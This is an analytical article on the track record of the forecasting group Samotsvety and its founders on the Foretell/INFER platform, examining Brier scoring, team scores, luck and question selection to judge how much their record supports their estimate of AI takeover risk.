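# The track records of Samotsvety and similar forecasting teams, and what they say about the teams' AI catastrophe estimates

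## The teams, the platforms and how forecasts are scored

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters, most of them with other jobs, who publish numerical probabilities for political, military and technological events. Its three founders competed as a team on a US policy forecasting platform and came first in the 2020 and 2021 seasons. The group had grown by September 2022, when eleven members estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) by 2100 (*Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*).

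Nobody can check that number against events for a long time, so readers deciding whether to believe it tend to look at the people behind it, who have won forecasting competitions. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote of the platform victory that "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'", a passage that Samotsvety reproduce on their home page. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, told the news site Vox that he admired Samotsvety's accuracy and their habit of scoring themselves. Samotsvety excerpt the interview in *Media mentions*.

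The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland, which later ran the platform, gives a sound general argument for this praise in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*: scored forecasters build a record that others can verify, while pundits rarely have to answer for being wrong. But most of the platform's questions were about near-term events, and the AI estimate is for something that has never happened, over a period that runs to the end of the century. How far the record supports the estimate depends on what the scores measure, whom the winners beat, and which questions they beat them on.

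### The group

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland were Samotsvety's main founders, according to the *Samotsvety Forecasting* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020), published on the platform's blog, describes their routine. Each week the three picked two questions, researched them separately, and then argued over their differing probabilities for about an hour on Sunday. Sempere led the individual leaderboard at the time, though the platform had scored only 20 questions.

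These three founders won the team victories. Others joined later with track records from elsewhere. Samotsvety list sixteen members, including a machine learning PhD student, a former public health doctor, a philosopher and a finance professional. The list marks eight members as superforecasters, but none of the founders. Another member is Molly Hickman, whom Pineda described in a 2020 post as a master's student new to probabilistic forecasting and already near the top of the leaderboard.

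The title "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The Good Judgment Project won, and each year it gave the title to the top 2% of its forecasters and put them into teams of ten to fifteen, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Its commercial successor, Good Judgment, still certifies superforecasters after top results in its tournaments or on its public site, Good Judgment Open. The title therefore reflects results on a different platform from the one where Samotsvety's founders won.

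The group's published work has shifted towards rare disasters. Samotsvety list a 2021 report on prediction markets for the lending company Upstart, then a March 2022 estimate of the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month (24 in a million). Their list continues with the AI risk forecasts of September 2022, revised estimates in January 2023 of when advanced AI will arrive, and a set of probabilities in October 2024 for catastrophes that kill more than a million people in a year.

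### One platform, three names

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, founded the platform in early 2020 as CSET-Foretell, a pilot project on technology and security policy. CSET wanted to break questions that were too large to forecast into measurable pieces. It tried this on the question of how the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would develop, and used the crowd's forecasts to narrow disagreements among experts.

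In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, told users that ARLIS and the software company Cultivate Labs would run it and that US government policymakers would define the questions. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, provided the money, recommending $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms. RAND and Cultivate Labs agreed to rebrand INFER in February 2024, and RAND launched the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) that September, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024).

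The programme has since closed. In its read-only archive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions over seven seasons. The seasons varied in length: one forecaster's profile, which the initiative hosted, shows that the "2020" season ran from 24 February 2020 to 31 March 2021 and ranked 152 people, while the 2021 season ran for the remaining nine months of 2021 and ranked 397.

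In 2021 the platform also began to pay some users, called Pro Forecasters, whom it selected mainly for their past accuracy and participation. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) reports that the 50 Pros in the first year were more accurate than the wider crowd and made 45% of all forecasts that season. Any 2021 "crowd" forecast may therefore owe a lot to Pros. For 2022 INFER doubled the number of Pros and offered them $200 a month for eight to ten hours of forecasting.

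### Scoring one forecast

Staff write a question with a deadline and a definite answer, users enter probabilities, and staff later rule on what happened. The platform then calculates a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If someone gives a 70% chance of rain, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this version, which runs from 0 to 1, and averages the scores of ten forecasts about share prices to get 0.218. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

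*Scoring Rules and the Brier Score* (Honner, 2023) uses a second widely used version, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain. The same 70% forecast then scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it does not. On a yes-or-no question this is double the first version, so it runs from 0 to 2. The choice makes no substantive difference, but people quote Brier scores without saying which version they mean, and a 0.2 on the first scale is a 0.4 on the second. Foretell's successors used the 0 to 2 scale. On whether the United States would strike Iran before August 2025, one user's results page at the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows a score of 1.646 relative to the crowd, which is worse than is possible on a scale that stops at 1.

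The Brier score has a property that makes it hard to game on a single question. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster really believes and *q* the one they report. On the 0 to 1 scale the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* relies on the same property for an index it derives from the Brier score.

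The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how uncertain the event is, and no amount of skill reduces it. A forecaster who always gives the true probability averages, in expectation, 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance. So readers can learn very little about skill from a raw Brier score unless they can compare it with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

### Beating the crowd, and by how much

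The platform therefore used the relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's on the same question. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. The platform's leaderboards ranked people on this measure, which INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) called Net Brier Points.

BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, wrote in an EA Forum explanation of the scoring system that a person who does not forecast gets no score, "which is effectively the median score". By his account, a relative score of zero matches the median participant. That is a lower bar than matching the crowd's pooled forecast, because the average of many people's probabilities is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

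In the rain example, a middling participant who says 50% scores 0.50 on the 0 to 2 scale whether or not it rains. Relative to that participant, the 70% forecaster gets 0.18 − 0.50 = −0.32 if it rains and 0.98 − 0.50 = +0.48 if it does not. If 70% is exactly right, the average over many such questions is 0.7 × (−0.32) + 0.3 × 0.48 = −0.08. The better forecaster still loses on three questions in ten, and each loss is six times the size of the average gain. A miss hurts the score more than a hit helps it, and BenRoesch reports that users complained about this more than almost anything else. Because better forecasters can still lose on individual questions, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong relative performance, assessed over many questions to reduce the effect of luck.

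Scores also depended on timing. The platform scored every day on which a question was open, carrying a forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. Only the last forecast of each day counted, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). A forecaster who was right early therefore gained more than one who was right late. If a question stays open for 100 days and days without a forecast count as zero, someone who holds an advantage of 0.30 from the first day finishes with −0.30, while someone who joins for the last 20 days with the same advantage finishes with −0.06. That difference reflects both foresight and longer participation.

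The platform then added up each person's relative scores across questions. This total grows with the number of questions a person answers as well as with their accuracy. If Ana answers 20 questions like the rain question and Ben answers 60, and both do exactly as well as they should expect, each has an average relative score of −0.08. Ana's total is −1.6 and Ben's is −4.8. Ben would be three times as far ahead of the crowd as Ana on a leaderboard, but someone who wants a forecast for tomorrow would have no reason to prefer his to hers.

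Ben's extra questions do give more confidence that his advantage is real. The scores in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.37. Ana's average over 20 independent questions is therefore about one standard error better than zero, and Ben's over 60 is about 1.7 standard errors better. Ben's total is three times Ana's, but the statistical evidence is only about 1.7 times as strong, and his average edge is no larger. Neither result would pass the usual test of two standard errors.

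Readers of a leaderboard need both the total score and the number of questions. In a ranking on AI questions from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the leader scored −0.929 over 21 questions, or about −0.04 each, while the forecaster in third place scored −0.764 on a single question. Their totals are close, but the third-place forecaster would be far ahead on average score because of one result. The scoring incentives are also imperfect. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that trying to improve one's own relative score can reduce the accuracy of the platform as a whole.

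### Calibration

Forecasters also judge themselves by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being very accurate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale. A neighbour who can sort the days into a drier half, with a 10% chance of rain, and a wetter half, with a 50% chance, is also perfectly calibrated but averages 0.17 and, unlike the first person, helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

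Recht (2026), a machine learning researcher who teaches a seminar on forecasting, makes a much stronger version of this point in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*. Recht describes a family of algorithms that set each new probability to correct the errors in earlier ones. These algorithms can do well on calibration checks and proper scoring rules without any model of what causes the events. Recht concludes that a good score doesn't prove that the forecaster knows how the world works.

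The mathematics is hard to dispute. But the argument is a weaker objection to relative scores, because rivals can use the same methods, and someone who keeps beating them must be doing something they are not, though that could be diligence more than insight. The argument is stronger for questions without feedback, because the algorithms work by correcting past errors, and a forecast about 2100 reveals no errors in time to be useful.

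### What a record can show

The best track records state the size of the forecasters' advantage, the group they were compared with, the set of questions and the period. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a good example from Metaculus, another forecasting site. Ten of its paid forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale. The p-value was 0.935, so the gap is indistinguishable from chance.

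Samotsvety's 2021 win on Foretell shows an advantage over the other teams that entered, on the questions its three members chose to answer between 31 March and 31 December of that year. The size of the advantage is different when Samotsvety is compared with the Pro Forecasters or the median participant. The 2021 season ranked 397 people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Samotsvety also quote, has introduced Lifland as someone people could plausibly call "the best forecaster in the world".

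## Samotsvety's results from 2020 to 2022 and who can confirm them

Such praise relies on a few numbers that Samotsvety publish about themselves. Their website lists the team's score for each of the first two seasons next to the runner-up's, and for 2021 it also lists the score of the platform's paid Pro Forecasters. These are relative Brier scores, where lower is better and zero is roughly the median participant. The team's scores cover only the three founders.

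Two sets of figures exist for 2021. The version of the page saved in Sempere's public code repository on 18 September 2022 (Samotsvety, 2022) shows a smaller lead than the current page. For 2022, the team gives a placing but no score. INFER's end-of-year review, *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022), gives a score for only one team, the Pro Forecasters.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Pro Forecasters | Lead over second team | Ratio to second team |
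|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given | 0.850 | 14.7 |
| 2021, September 2022 version | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 | 1.391 | 2.3 |
| 2021, current version | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 | 2.370 | 3.7 |
| 2022 | not given | not given | −0.779 | unknown | unknown |

By these figures, the team won both of the first two seasons by a clear margin. In 2020 the founders did better as a team than individually. Samotsvety report that they finished fifth, sixth and seventh as individuals, which puts all three in the top 5% of the 152 people on the season's leaderboard. But Pineda counted more than 500 people with accuracy scores as early as November 2020, so the leaderboard presumably left out people who had answered very few questions. Seventh place among more than 500 people is in the top 1.5%.

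The Pro Forecasters' 2021 result looks odd because INFER reported that they were more accurate than the wider crowd that year, yet in September 2022 their team score was slightly worse than the median participant's. The Pros made 45% of that season's forecasts, so they must often have been competing largely with one another, and a group that makes up nearly half of a field cannot score far above the field's median. Samotsvety's lead over the Pros (2.494 in the earlier version, 2.992 in the later one) is therefore good evidence that the three founders did unusually well, but a poor measure of how much better they were than a typical paid forecaster.

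### Why the 2021 figures changed

Between the two versions, Samotsvety's score improved by 0.829 and the Pros' by 0.331, while the second-best team's got worse by 0.150. Samotsvety do not name the second-best team, so it may not be the same one in both versions. The season ended on 31 December 2021, more than eight months before the earlier version.

The probable cause is that many of the season's questions took a long time to settle. While the platform ran, each forecaster had a public profile page with a relative score for every question. Lifland's page of 2021 scores at the RAND Forecasting Initiative includes seven questions that closed after 15 September 2022, the last in September 2023. Together they improved his total by 0.527. Most of that came from one question, whether the Chinese politician Chen Min'er would sit on the Politburo's Standing Committee at the end of 2022, on which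 Lifland beat the median by 0.426. He lost 0.161 on a question about visas for technology workers. Yagudin's page on the same site includes four questions that closed after 15 September 2022, which together improved his total by 0.086.

The platform's own statements are consistent with this. According to its RAND Forecasting Initiative FAQ, team rankings changed automatically whenever staff scored a question. In December 2022, INFER told forecasters to expect new rankings in January because many questions would close at the end of the year.

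So late questions certainly moved the 2021 scores in Samotsvety's favour, but they may not account for the whole change. Even added together, Lifland's and Yagudin's late gains come to 0.613, which is less than the team's 0.829. Sempere could have supplied the rest, since he seems to have climbed from fourth to second in the individual ranking over the same period.

A new member could also have changed the team's score, but this is the less likely explanation because Samotsvety still describe the winning team as the three founders. The platform did let teams add people later, and the current page lists four individual placings for 2021, where the earlier version listed three. If the fourth person, apparently Molly Hickman, had joined the team on the platform, Hickman's results might have counted towards its score.

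None of this suggests that anyone adjusted the numbers to make them look better, but anyone who quotes the 2021 margin should give its date. The result was even less settled when it became famous, because 15 of the questions on Lifland's 2021 list were still open on 14 March 2022, the day Alexander wrote that "the science has spoken".

### "Around twice as good"

Alexander's verdict comes from *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about forecasts of the war in Ukraine. He had declined a friend's offer of a refuge in an empty part of Northern California in case of nuclear war, and Samotsvety's newly published estimate of the risk reassured him that he had been right to stay. He introduced the team as winners of the Foretell competition by "an absolutely obscene margin", and supported this by quoting a description of them as "around twice as good as the next-best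 team" by relative Brier score.

Alexander was therefore vouching for a forecast about nuclear war over the following month. The AI takeover estimate appeared six months later, and his post contains no Samotsvety forecast about AI.

Even in the nuclear forecast, only three of the eight forecasters whose views Samotsvety (2022) combined had been on the team that won the competition. Those three were the group's founders. Jonathan Mann and Juan Cambeiro belonged to the group but not to the winning team, and the other three were outsiders at the time, although two of them later joined.

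Samotsvety multiplied a chain of probabilities. A simple version of its model has a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within the month, an 18% chance that a weapon then hits London, a 25% chance that a well-informed person fails to leave in time, and a 78% chance that the bomb kills someone who stays. The product is about 24 in a million. Individual forecasters ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. The published figure of 24 excludes the highest and lowest forecasts, and including them lowers the aggregate to 3.1. A win on Foretell doesn't help in choosing between 24 and 3.1, because that choice depends on how to treat one extremely low forecast.

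The phrase that Alexander quoted probably came from Samotsvety, although it does not appear in their own copy of the nuclear forecast, where they write only that they won the first two seasons and have strong records elsewhere. In the September 2022 version of their page, they captioned a screenshot of the 2021 leaderboard with very similar words, "a bit more than twice as good as the next best team". The caption described the leaderboard correctly, because −2.43 is 2.3 times −1.039.

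The ratio is a poor measure of accuracy. Samotsvety's lead over the runner-up grew from 0.850 in 2020 to 1.391 or 2.370 in 2021, yet the ratio was 15 in 2020 and much lower in 2021. The 2020 ratio is large only because the runner-up's score was so close to zero. With the same forecasts from Samotsvety, the ratio would have doubled to 29 if the runner-up had scored −0.031 instead of −0.062, and it would have been negative and meaningless if the runner-up had scored +0.062.

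The scale's zero point depends on which forecasters take part, so a score twice as high doesn't mean a team forecast twice as well. Scores also add up across questions, so a team can double its score just by answering twice as many.

The 2021 result might mean that Samotsvety's error was roughly 17% lower than the runner-up's. This estimate assumes that both teams answered 50 questions, that the team scores are sums over questions, and that the median participant averaged 0.30 on the 0 to 2 scale. On the later figures, Samotsvety's average would then be 0.30 − 3.259/50, or about 0.235, and the runner-up's would be about 0.282. Samotsvety do not give the number of questions behind either team score, so 50 is a guess, but Lifland's public list for 2021 runs to at least three pages of 20. With fewer questions, the advantage per question would be larger.

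Samotsvety also publish members' raw Brier scores from Good Judgment Open alongside the median score of other forecasters, which allows a proper ratio. Yagudin's score is 0.185 against a median of 0.275, Sempere's is 0.206 against 0.290, and Lifland's is 0.230 against 0.301, so the founders' errors are 24% to 33% smaller than the median. Halving the median error would require a ratio of 0.5, and no member who reports a ratio has one below 0.63. These are strong results on a second platform, though the median forecaster is easier to beat than the second-best team in a competition. The members reported these results themselves, and forecasters choose their questions on this site too.

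### The 2022 season

Samotsvety write that they "still hold 1st place in 2022", despite taking part less. They give no team score, runner-up or individual places for the season. The same sentence was in the September 2022 version, when the season had more than three months left, so it is best read as a mid-season standing that nobody has updated.

First place with reduced participation would be impressive on a cumulative score if it held to the end, but standings in the middle of a season can change quickly. In *Progress Open Thread November 2020* (2020), an EA Forum discussion, Sempere reported that two questions had just taken him from second to first on Foretell, but he finished that season fifth. The questions were whether China would put an American company on its list of unreliable entities before the US election and whether hackers would leak private messages they had stolen from Twitter.

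INFER's review of 2022 does not mention Samotsvety or give a final team ranking, so it cannot confirm where Samotsvety placed. INFER reported that 86 people had qualified as Pro Forecasters and had made nearly 20,000 of the site's more than 33,000 forecasts, across 233 questions. The Pros' team score was −0.779 in December 2022 (lower is better), which INFER called significantly more accurate than the site average. If the leaderboard ranked the Pros alongside ordinary teams, Samotsvety needed a score below −0.779 to be ahead of them at that point, when many questions had yet to close.

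The 2022 season therefore adds little to the case for the team's skill. The individual leaderboard had 450 people, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, up from 397 the year before. A confirmed third win against this larger field would have been valuable evidence that the first two were not luck.

### How the platform built a team score

Interpreting −0.912 or −3.259 requires knowing how the platform combined three people's scores into one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative FAQ describes how users formed teams and links to explanations of individual scoring, but it gives no formula for team scores. Public scores rule out the simplest formula but are consistent with several others.

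The platform cannot have calculated the team's score by simply adding up the members' totals. Yagudin's page at the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 15 questions for the 2020 season, with a total of −0.587 (lower is better). Samotsvety place him seventh that year and the other two founders just above him. Those two must therefore have scored −0.587 or lower each, so the three totals must add up to −1.76 or lower, but the team's score was −0.912.

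The −2.43 could be an average of the three founders' totals, but that would require a surprisingly large gap between first and second place. In September 2022 Samotsvety listed Hickman second in the 2021 individual ranking with −1.684, behind one founder and ahead of the other two. For the founders to average −2.43, the one in first place would have needed about −3.92 or better, more than twice Hickman's score.

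The platform may instead have calculated a team score for each question, either by averaging the members' scores or by scoring their pooled forecast, and then added up those scores. Averaging would usually give a total between the average and the sum of the members' totals, depending on how many questions they had in common, and −0.912 could easily fall in that range. The FAQ also mentions that members could compare their team's "aggregate consensus" with the crowd forecast, so the platform did calculate a pooled forecast for each team.

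The Pros' 2022 score fits this reading poorly. Spread over 233 questions, −0.779 comes to about −0.003 per question, a tiny advantage on a scale that runs to 2, and INFER would hardly have called that significantly more accurate. INFER's description fits better if the score is an average of 86 people's season totals. The two sets of figures suggest different formulas, and only the platform's operators could say which one they used.

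How the platform scored teams affects what Samotsvety's win shows. If it scored pooled forecasts, part of the lead came from the usual benefit of averaging, which a team gets only when its members answer the same questions. If it averaged season totals, the lead reflects how good each founder was and how many questions each answered. In both cases, the three founders discussed some of their forecasts every week, so the score is weaker evidence of how each would have done alone.

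### Who can confirm each claim

The public can check the individual results much more easily than the team results. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's permanent archive has an all-time leaderboard and one for each season, with forecasters listed under their chosen usernames. The founders went by elifland, yagudin and Loki (Sempere). The contents described on the archive's front page include these individual leaderboards and a list of the scored questions, but no team leaderboards.

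| Claim | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' individual places in 2020 and 2021 | Platform's individual leaderboards | Anyone, in the archive |
| Founders' scores on single questions | Profile pages that were open while the platform ran | Anyone with a saved copy |
| Pro Forecasters' −0.779 in 2022 | INFER's published review | Anyone |
| First place in 2021 and the team scores | Leaderboard behind a login, and the team's screenshot | Registered users at the time |
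| First place in 2020 and the team scores | Leaderboard behind a login | Registered users at the time |
| First place in 2022 | Leaderboard behind a login, in mid-season | Registered users at the time |

Samotsvety say their leaderboard links require signing in, so they also provide a screenshot of the 2021 season. The platform has since closed and its accounts are gone, so nobody can sign in any more. Readers must now rely on the screenshot for 2021 and on the team's own account for 2020 and 2022.

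This evidence is weaker than a public record but still has some value. Samotsvety published its figures while the leaderboards were live and linked to the exact pages. INFER had more than 2,500 users in 2022, including the members of the teams Samotsvety claimed to have beaten, and any of them could have quickly exposed a false claim. Samotsvety also had little reason to invent a result that readers could disprove by following its links. It is reasonable to accept that the team won in 2020 and 2021, though the exact margins are somewhat less certain.

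The open pages also support parts of this account. Yagudin's total of −0.587 for 2020 is consistent with his claimed seventh place, just ahead of the −0.529 that Samotsvety report for Hickman in eighth. Pineda, writing for the platform during the first season, interviewed Sempere as one of its top forecasters. Neither the total nor the interview confirms a team score.

Samotsvety say they were fourth on another site, Insight Prediction, because of a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine. The team's successful bet does not mean that each member was ahead of the crowd. On Foretell's question about the invasion, Lifland beat the median participant by 0.130, while Yagudin did slightly worse than the median, by 0.022, according to their pages at the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Because the platform scored every day, Yagudin may have had the right view in the final weeks and still lost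 points for earlier forecasts.

### Inconsistencies on the team's page

Several statements on the current page are inconsistent with each other, though most of the inconsistencies have ordinary explanations. Samotsvety describe a team of three but then report that "individually we finished 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th" in 2021. Hickman's own entry lists fourth place that season, so the four placings probably cover everyone who belonged to the wider group by the time someone revised the page. The September 2022 version listed first, third and fourth, and omitted Hickman's second place.

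This leaves Yagudin in fifth, but his entry still lists him as third. He was third in September 2022, and nobody seems to have updated the entry when the late questions closed. The same 2022 version of the page dated one member's profile to 2032. People evidently update the page by hand and at different times, so a few of its numbers are probably out of date.

Lifland's entry, which lists him as first "for seasons one and two individually" as of February 2024, is harder to explain. The top of the same page lists the founders as fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020, and the other two founders' entries give fifth and seventh, so Lifland should have been sixth. He may have been counting differently, since INFER called 2022 its own inaugural season, but the rest of the page counts from 2020. Sixth place also fits the scores better. Twenty of Lifland's 2020 questions, on the first of two pages at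 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, total only −0.293, about half of Yagudin's total for the season. Lifland would have needed good results on the remaining questions just to pass Yagudin, and far better ones to win. Until someone checks the archive's 2020 leaderboard, which can settle the question, nobody should cite Lifland as the winner of that season.

No outside party seems to have audited the record. Alexander repeated a comparison that probably came from the team, and Matheny's praise in Vox was for accuracy in general. The scoring itself comes closest to independent verification, because platform staff, who had no stake in who won, decided how each question had turned out, and software scored everyone by the same rule. An auditor could check the individual results further by adding up saved score pages and comparing the totals with the archive. To check the team results, an auditor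 would need RAND or Cultivate Labs to release the old team leaderboards, each team's membership and the formula.

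## How much of the margin is skill

Anyone who adds up the saved score pages can also test how much of the founders' lead reflects skill. Part of the lead could have come from luck, a good choice of questions, a flaw in the scoring rule, or more work than the average user put in.

### Luck

A tournament can measure skill because the uncertainty of the events adds the same amount to the expected Brier score of everyone who answers the same questions. The expected difference between two contestants' scores therefore depends only on how far each person's probabilities were from the true probabilities, as the Berkeley statistician Aldous points out. Actual scores also depend on which events happened, and that noise averages out only over many questions.

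Even a perfect forecaster will usually fail to finish near the top of a short tournament. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with 100 participants and 30 questions about quantities. One participant knew the exact distribution behind every answer, but reached the top five only about 10% of the time, twice as often as someone picked at random. Forecasters who slightly misplaced the centre of the distribution reached the top five about 15% of the time, because their errors made their scores more variable, which raises the chance of a very high rank.

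Lifland's 2021 season is a good one to check for luck because he finished first. Two pages of his scores at the RAND Forecasting Initiative list 36 different questions from that season. His total over these questions is −2.343 (lower is better), an average of −0.065, and he beat the median participant on 25 of them. His scores on single questions ranged from −0.426 to +0.161, with a standard deviation of 0.122. The standard error of his average is therefore 0.020, so his average is 3.2 standard errors better than zero.

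Aldous's formula can translate that advantage into percentage points. If all the questions were yes-or-no and the median participant's probabilities were typically 25 percentage points away from the true probabilities, an advantage of 0.065 on the 0 to 2 scale would mean that Lifland's were typically about 17 points away.

Five of the 20 questions that closed last account for 94% of his net advantage on those 20. That share overstates how much he relies on a few questions, because his losses on others cancel out many of his smaller wins. A fairer check is to remove both his five best and his five worst results from all 36 questions, which only reduces his average advantage from 0.065 to 0.051.

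Related questions are a more serious problem, because the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. Four of the 36 were about one Chinese Communist Party congress: whether Xi Jinping would still be General Secretary at the end of 2022, and whether Li Keqiang, Hu Chunhua and Chen Min'er would sit on the Politburo's Standing Committee. Together they contributed −0.572, almost a quarter of Lifland's total. All of that gain came from the questions about Hu and Chen, and one correct idea about the party's new leadership could have produced both results.

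Without those four questions, Lifland's average is −0.055, still 2.9 standard errors better than zero. But his list also includes two questions on trade with China, two on funding for technology companies and two on H-1B visas for technology workers. If the 36 questions carried only as much information as 18 independent ones, the standard error would rise to 0.029 and his average would be 2.3 standard errors better than zero, which is good but far from overwhelming evidence of skill.

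The table adds the other founders' scores from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, split by season, so that their results can be checked in the same way. Sempere's figures and Yagudin's 2020 figures cover every question they answered, while the other rows cover part of the season.

| Forecaster and season | Questions | Better than median | Total | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
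| Lifland, 2020 | 20 | 14 | −0.293 | −0.015 | 0.022 |
| Lifland, 2021 | 36 | 25 | −2.343 | −0.065 | 0.020 |
| Sempere, 2020 | 18 | 17 | −0.757 | −0.042 | 0.018 |
| Sempere, 2021 | 35 | 25 | −1.669 | −0.048 | 0.015 |
| Yagudin, 2020 | 15 | 13 | −0.587 | −0.039 | 0.020 |
| Yagudin, 2021 | 27 | 24 | −1.001 | −0.037 | 0.014 |

Sempere's totals are consistent with the places the team claims for him. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page places him second, and his −1.669 is slightly better than the −1.624 it lists for Hickman, who came fourth in 2021.

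All six averages are better than zero, but Lifland's 2020 average is too close to zero to distinguish from luck. Over both seasons, his 56 questions average −0.047, with a standard error of 0.015. Sempere's 53 questions average −0.046, with a standard error of 0.012.

Counting wins is less informative than these averages. Yagudin beat the median on 24 of his 27 questions in 2021, but some of those wins were tiny. One of his monthly scores was −0.00008 on a question about whether China would seize a Taiwanese-occupied feature in the South China Sea, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Anyone who says 0% when the median participant says 1% will beat the median on nearly every question of this kind without showing much foresight.

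The three records are also not independent. Lifland and Sempere both answered 24 of the table's questions from 2021, and their scores on those questions correlate at about 0.56. All three founders did worse than the median on both H-1B questions. Their weekly discussions probably explain some of this. Some of it would have happened anyway, because everyone who disagreed with the crowd in the right direction gained whenever the crowd was badly wrong.

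Another problem is that people notice forecasters because they won. If 397 forecasters had no skill, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one of them would finish 3.2 standard errors ahead by luck. Lifland's 2021 score would therefore be weaker evidence of skill if he had been unknown before that season.

But the founders were already a team in 2020, when all three finished in the top seven, so the 2021 season was a new test of people already identified. They finished first, second and apparently fifth. If the ranking had been random, each would have had a 1.3% chance of reaching the top five. The real chance for an unskilled but active user was higher, because people who answer many questions tend to finish near the top or bottom of a cumulative ranking. The founders also shared research, which makes their three results weaker evidence than three independent ones.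 Even so, luck alone is a poor explanation for their 2021 results.

### Choosing which questions to answer

The founders could skip any question they liked. Under some scoring systems, forecasters can improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer, without becoming more accurate. Sempere and Lawsen prove several results about when this happens.

Suppose a site ranks people by their average Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale, and a forecaster's average is 0.16. If they know that an event has a 40% chance, their expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is worse than 0.16, so they should expect answering to worsen their average even though their forecast is perfect. The same is true of every event with a chance between 20% and 80%. Forecasts between 40% and 60% are certain to worsen the average, because even the better outcome gives a score above 0.16.

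Relative scores change the problem but do not remove it. If a site ranks people by their average relative score, a forecaster should answer only when they expect to beat the crowd by more than they usually do. In a discussion of the paper on the EA Forum, Sempere gave the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3% and a forecaster correctly says almost zero, the forecaster beats the crowd by only 0.0018. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to average −0.05 or better, where a negative score means beating the crowd. Answering would therefore worsen such a forecaster's average, even though the difference between 0% and 3% matters a great deal for a dam that size.

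Foretell ranked people by their total relative score. Sempere and Lawsen accept that this removes the incentive to skip questions, because any expected gain, however small, raises the total. But they argue that it creates an incentive to copy the crowd on every question one knows nothing about.

Their proof compares a forecaster's score with the average of everyone's scores. Suppose three people say 20%, 50% and 80%. If the event happens, they score 1.28, 0.50 and 0.08 on the 0 to 2 scale, an average of 0.62. A fourth person who copies the average forecast of 50% scores 0.50, beating the average score by 0.12. If the event does not happen, the gain is the same. The Brier score penalises large errors disproportionately, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. The copier's gain is exactly twice the variance of the forecasts.

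BenRoesch, the Cultivate Labs developer, disagreed about Foretell. He said copying the crowd was pointless because it gave the same result as not forecasting. He also defended relative scoring because it encourages people to choose questions where they can improve the crowd's forecast, which he called "exactly what we want". He accepted that there were edge cases, but said getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem.

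Whether copying guaranteed points is disputed, and the answer depends on what score the platform subtracts. In the example with three forecasters, the median score is 0.50, so the copier has no advantage over the median participant. If the platform's benchmark was the median, as BenRoesch says, copying did not guarantee points. A copier would probably still have gained a little over many questions, because a pooled forecast is usually more accurate than the median individual's.

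Copying cannot explain the founders' biggest wins, because a copier gains very little when the crowd is badly wrong. Lifland had to disagree with most participants to gain his advantages of 0.426 on the question about Chen Min'er and 0.291 on the one about export controls for Chinese chipmakers.

The choice of questions affects how far Lifland's average generalises. If the platform had made him answer another 36 questions on which he had no advantage, his total would be the same but his average would halve, to about −0.033. Knowing where the crowd is likely to be wrong is a useful skill, but it doesn't help much with a question someone else has chosen. A client who commissions a forecast should therefore expect a smaller advantage than the founders had on questions they picked.

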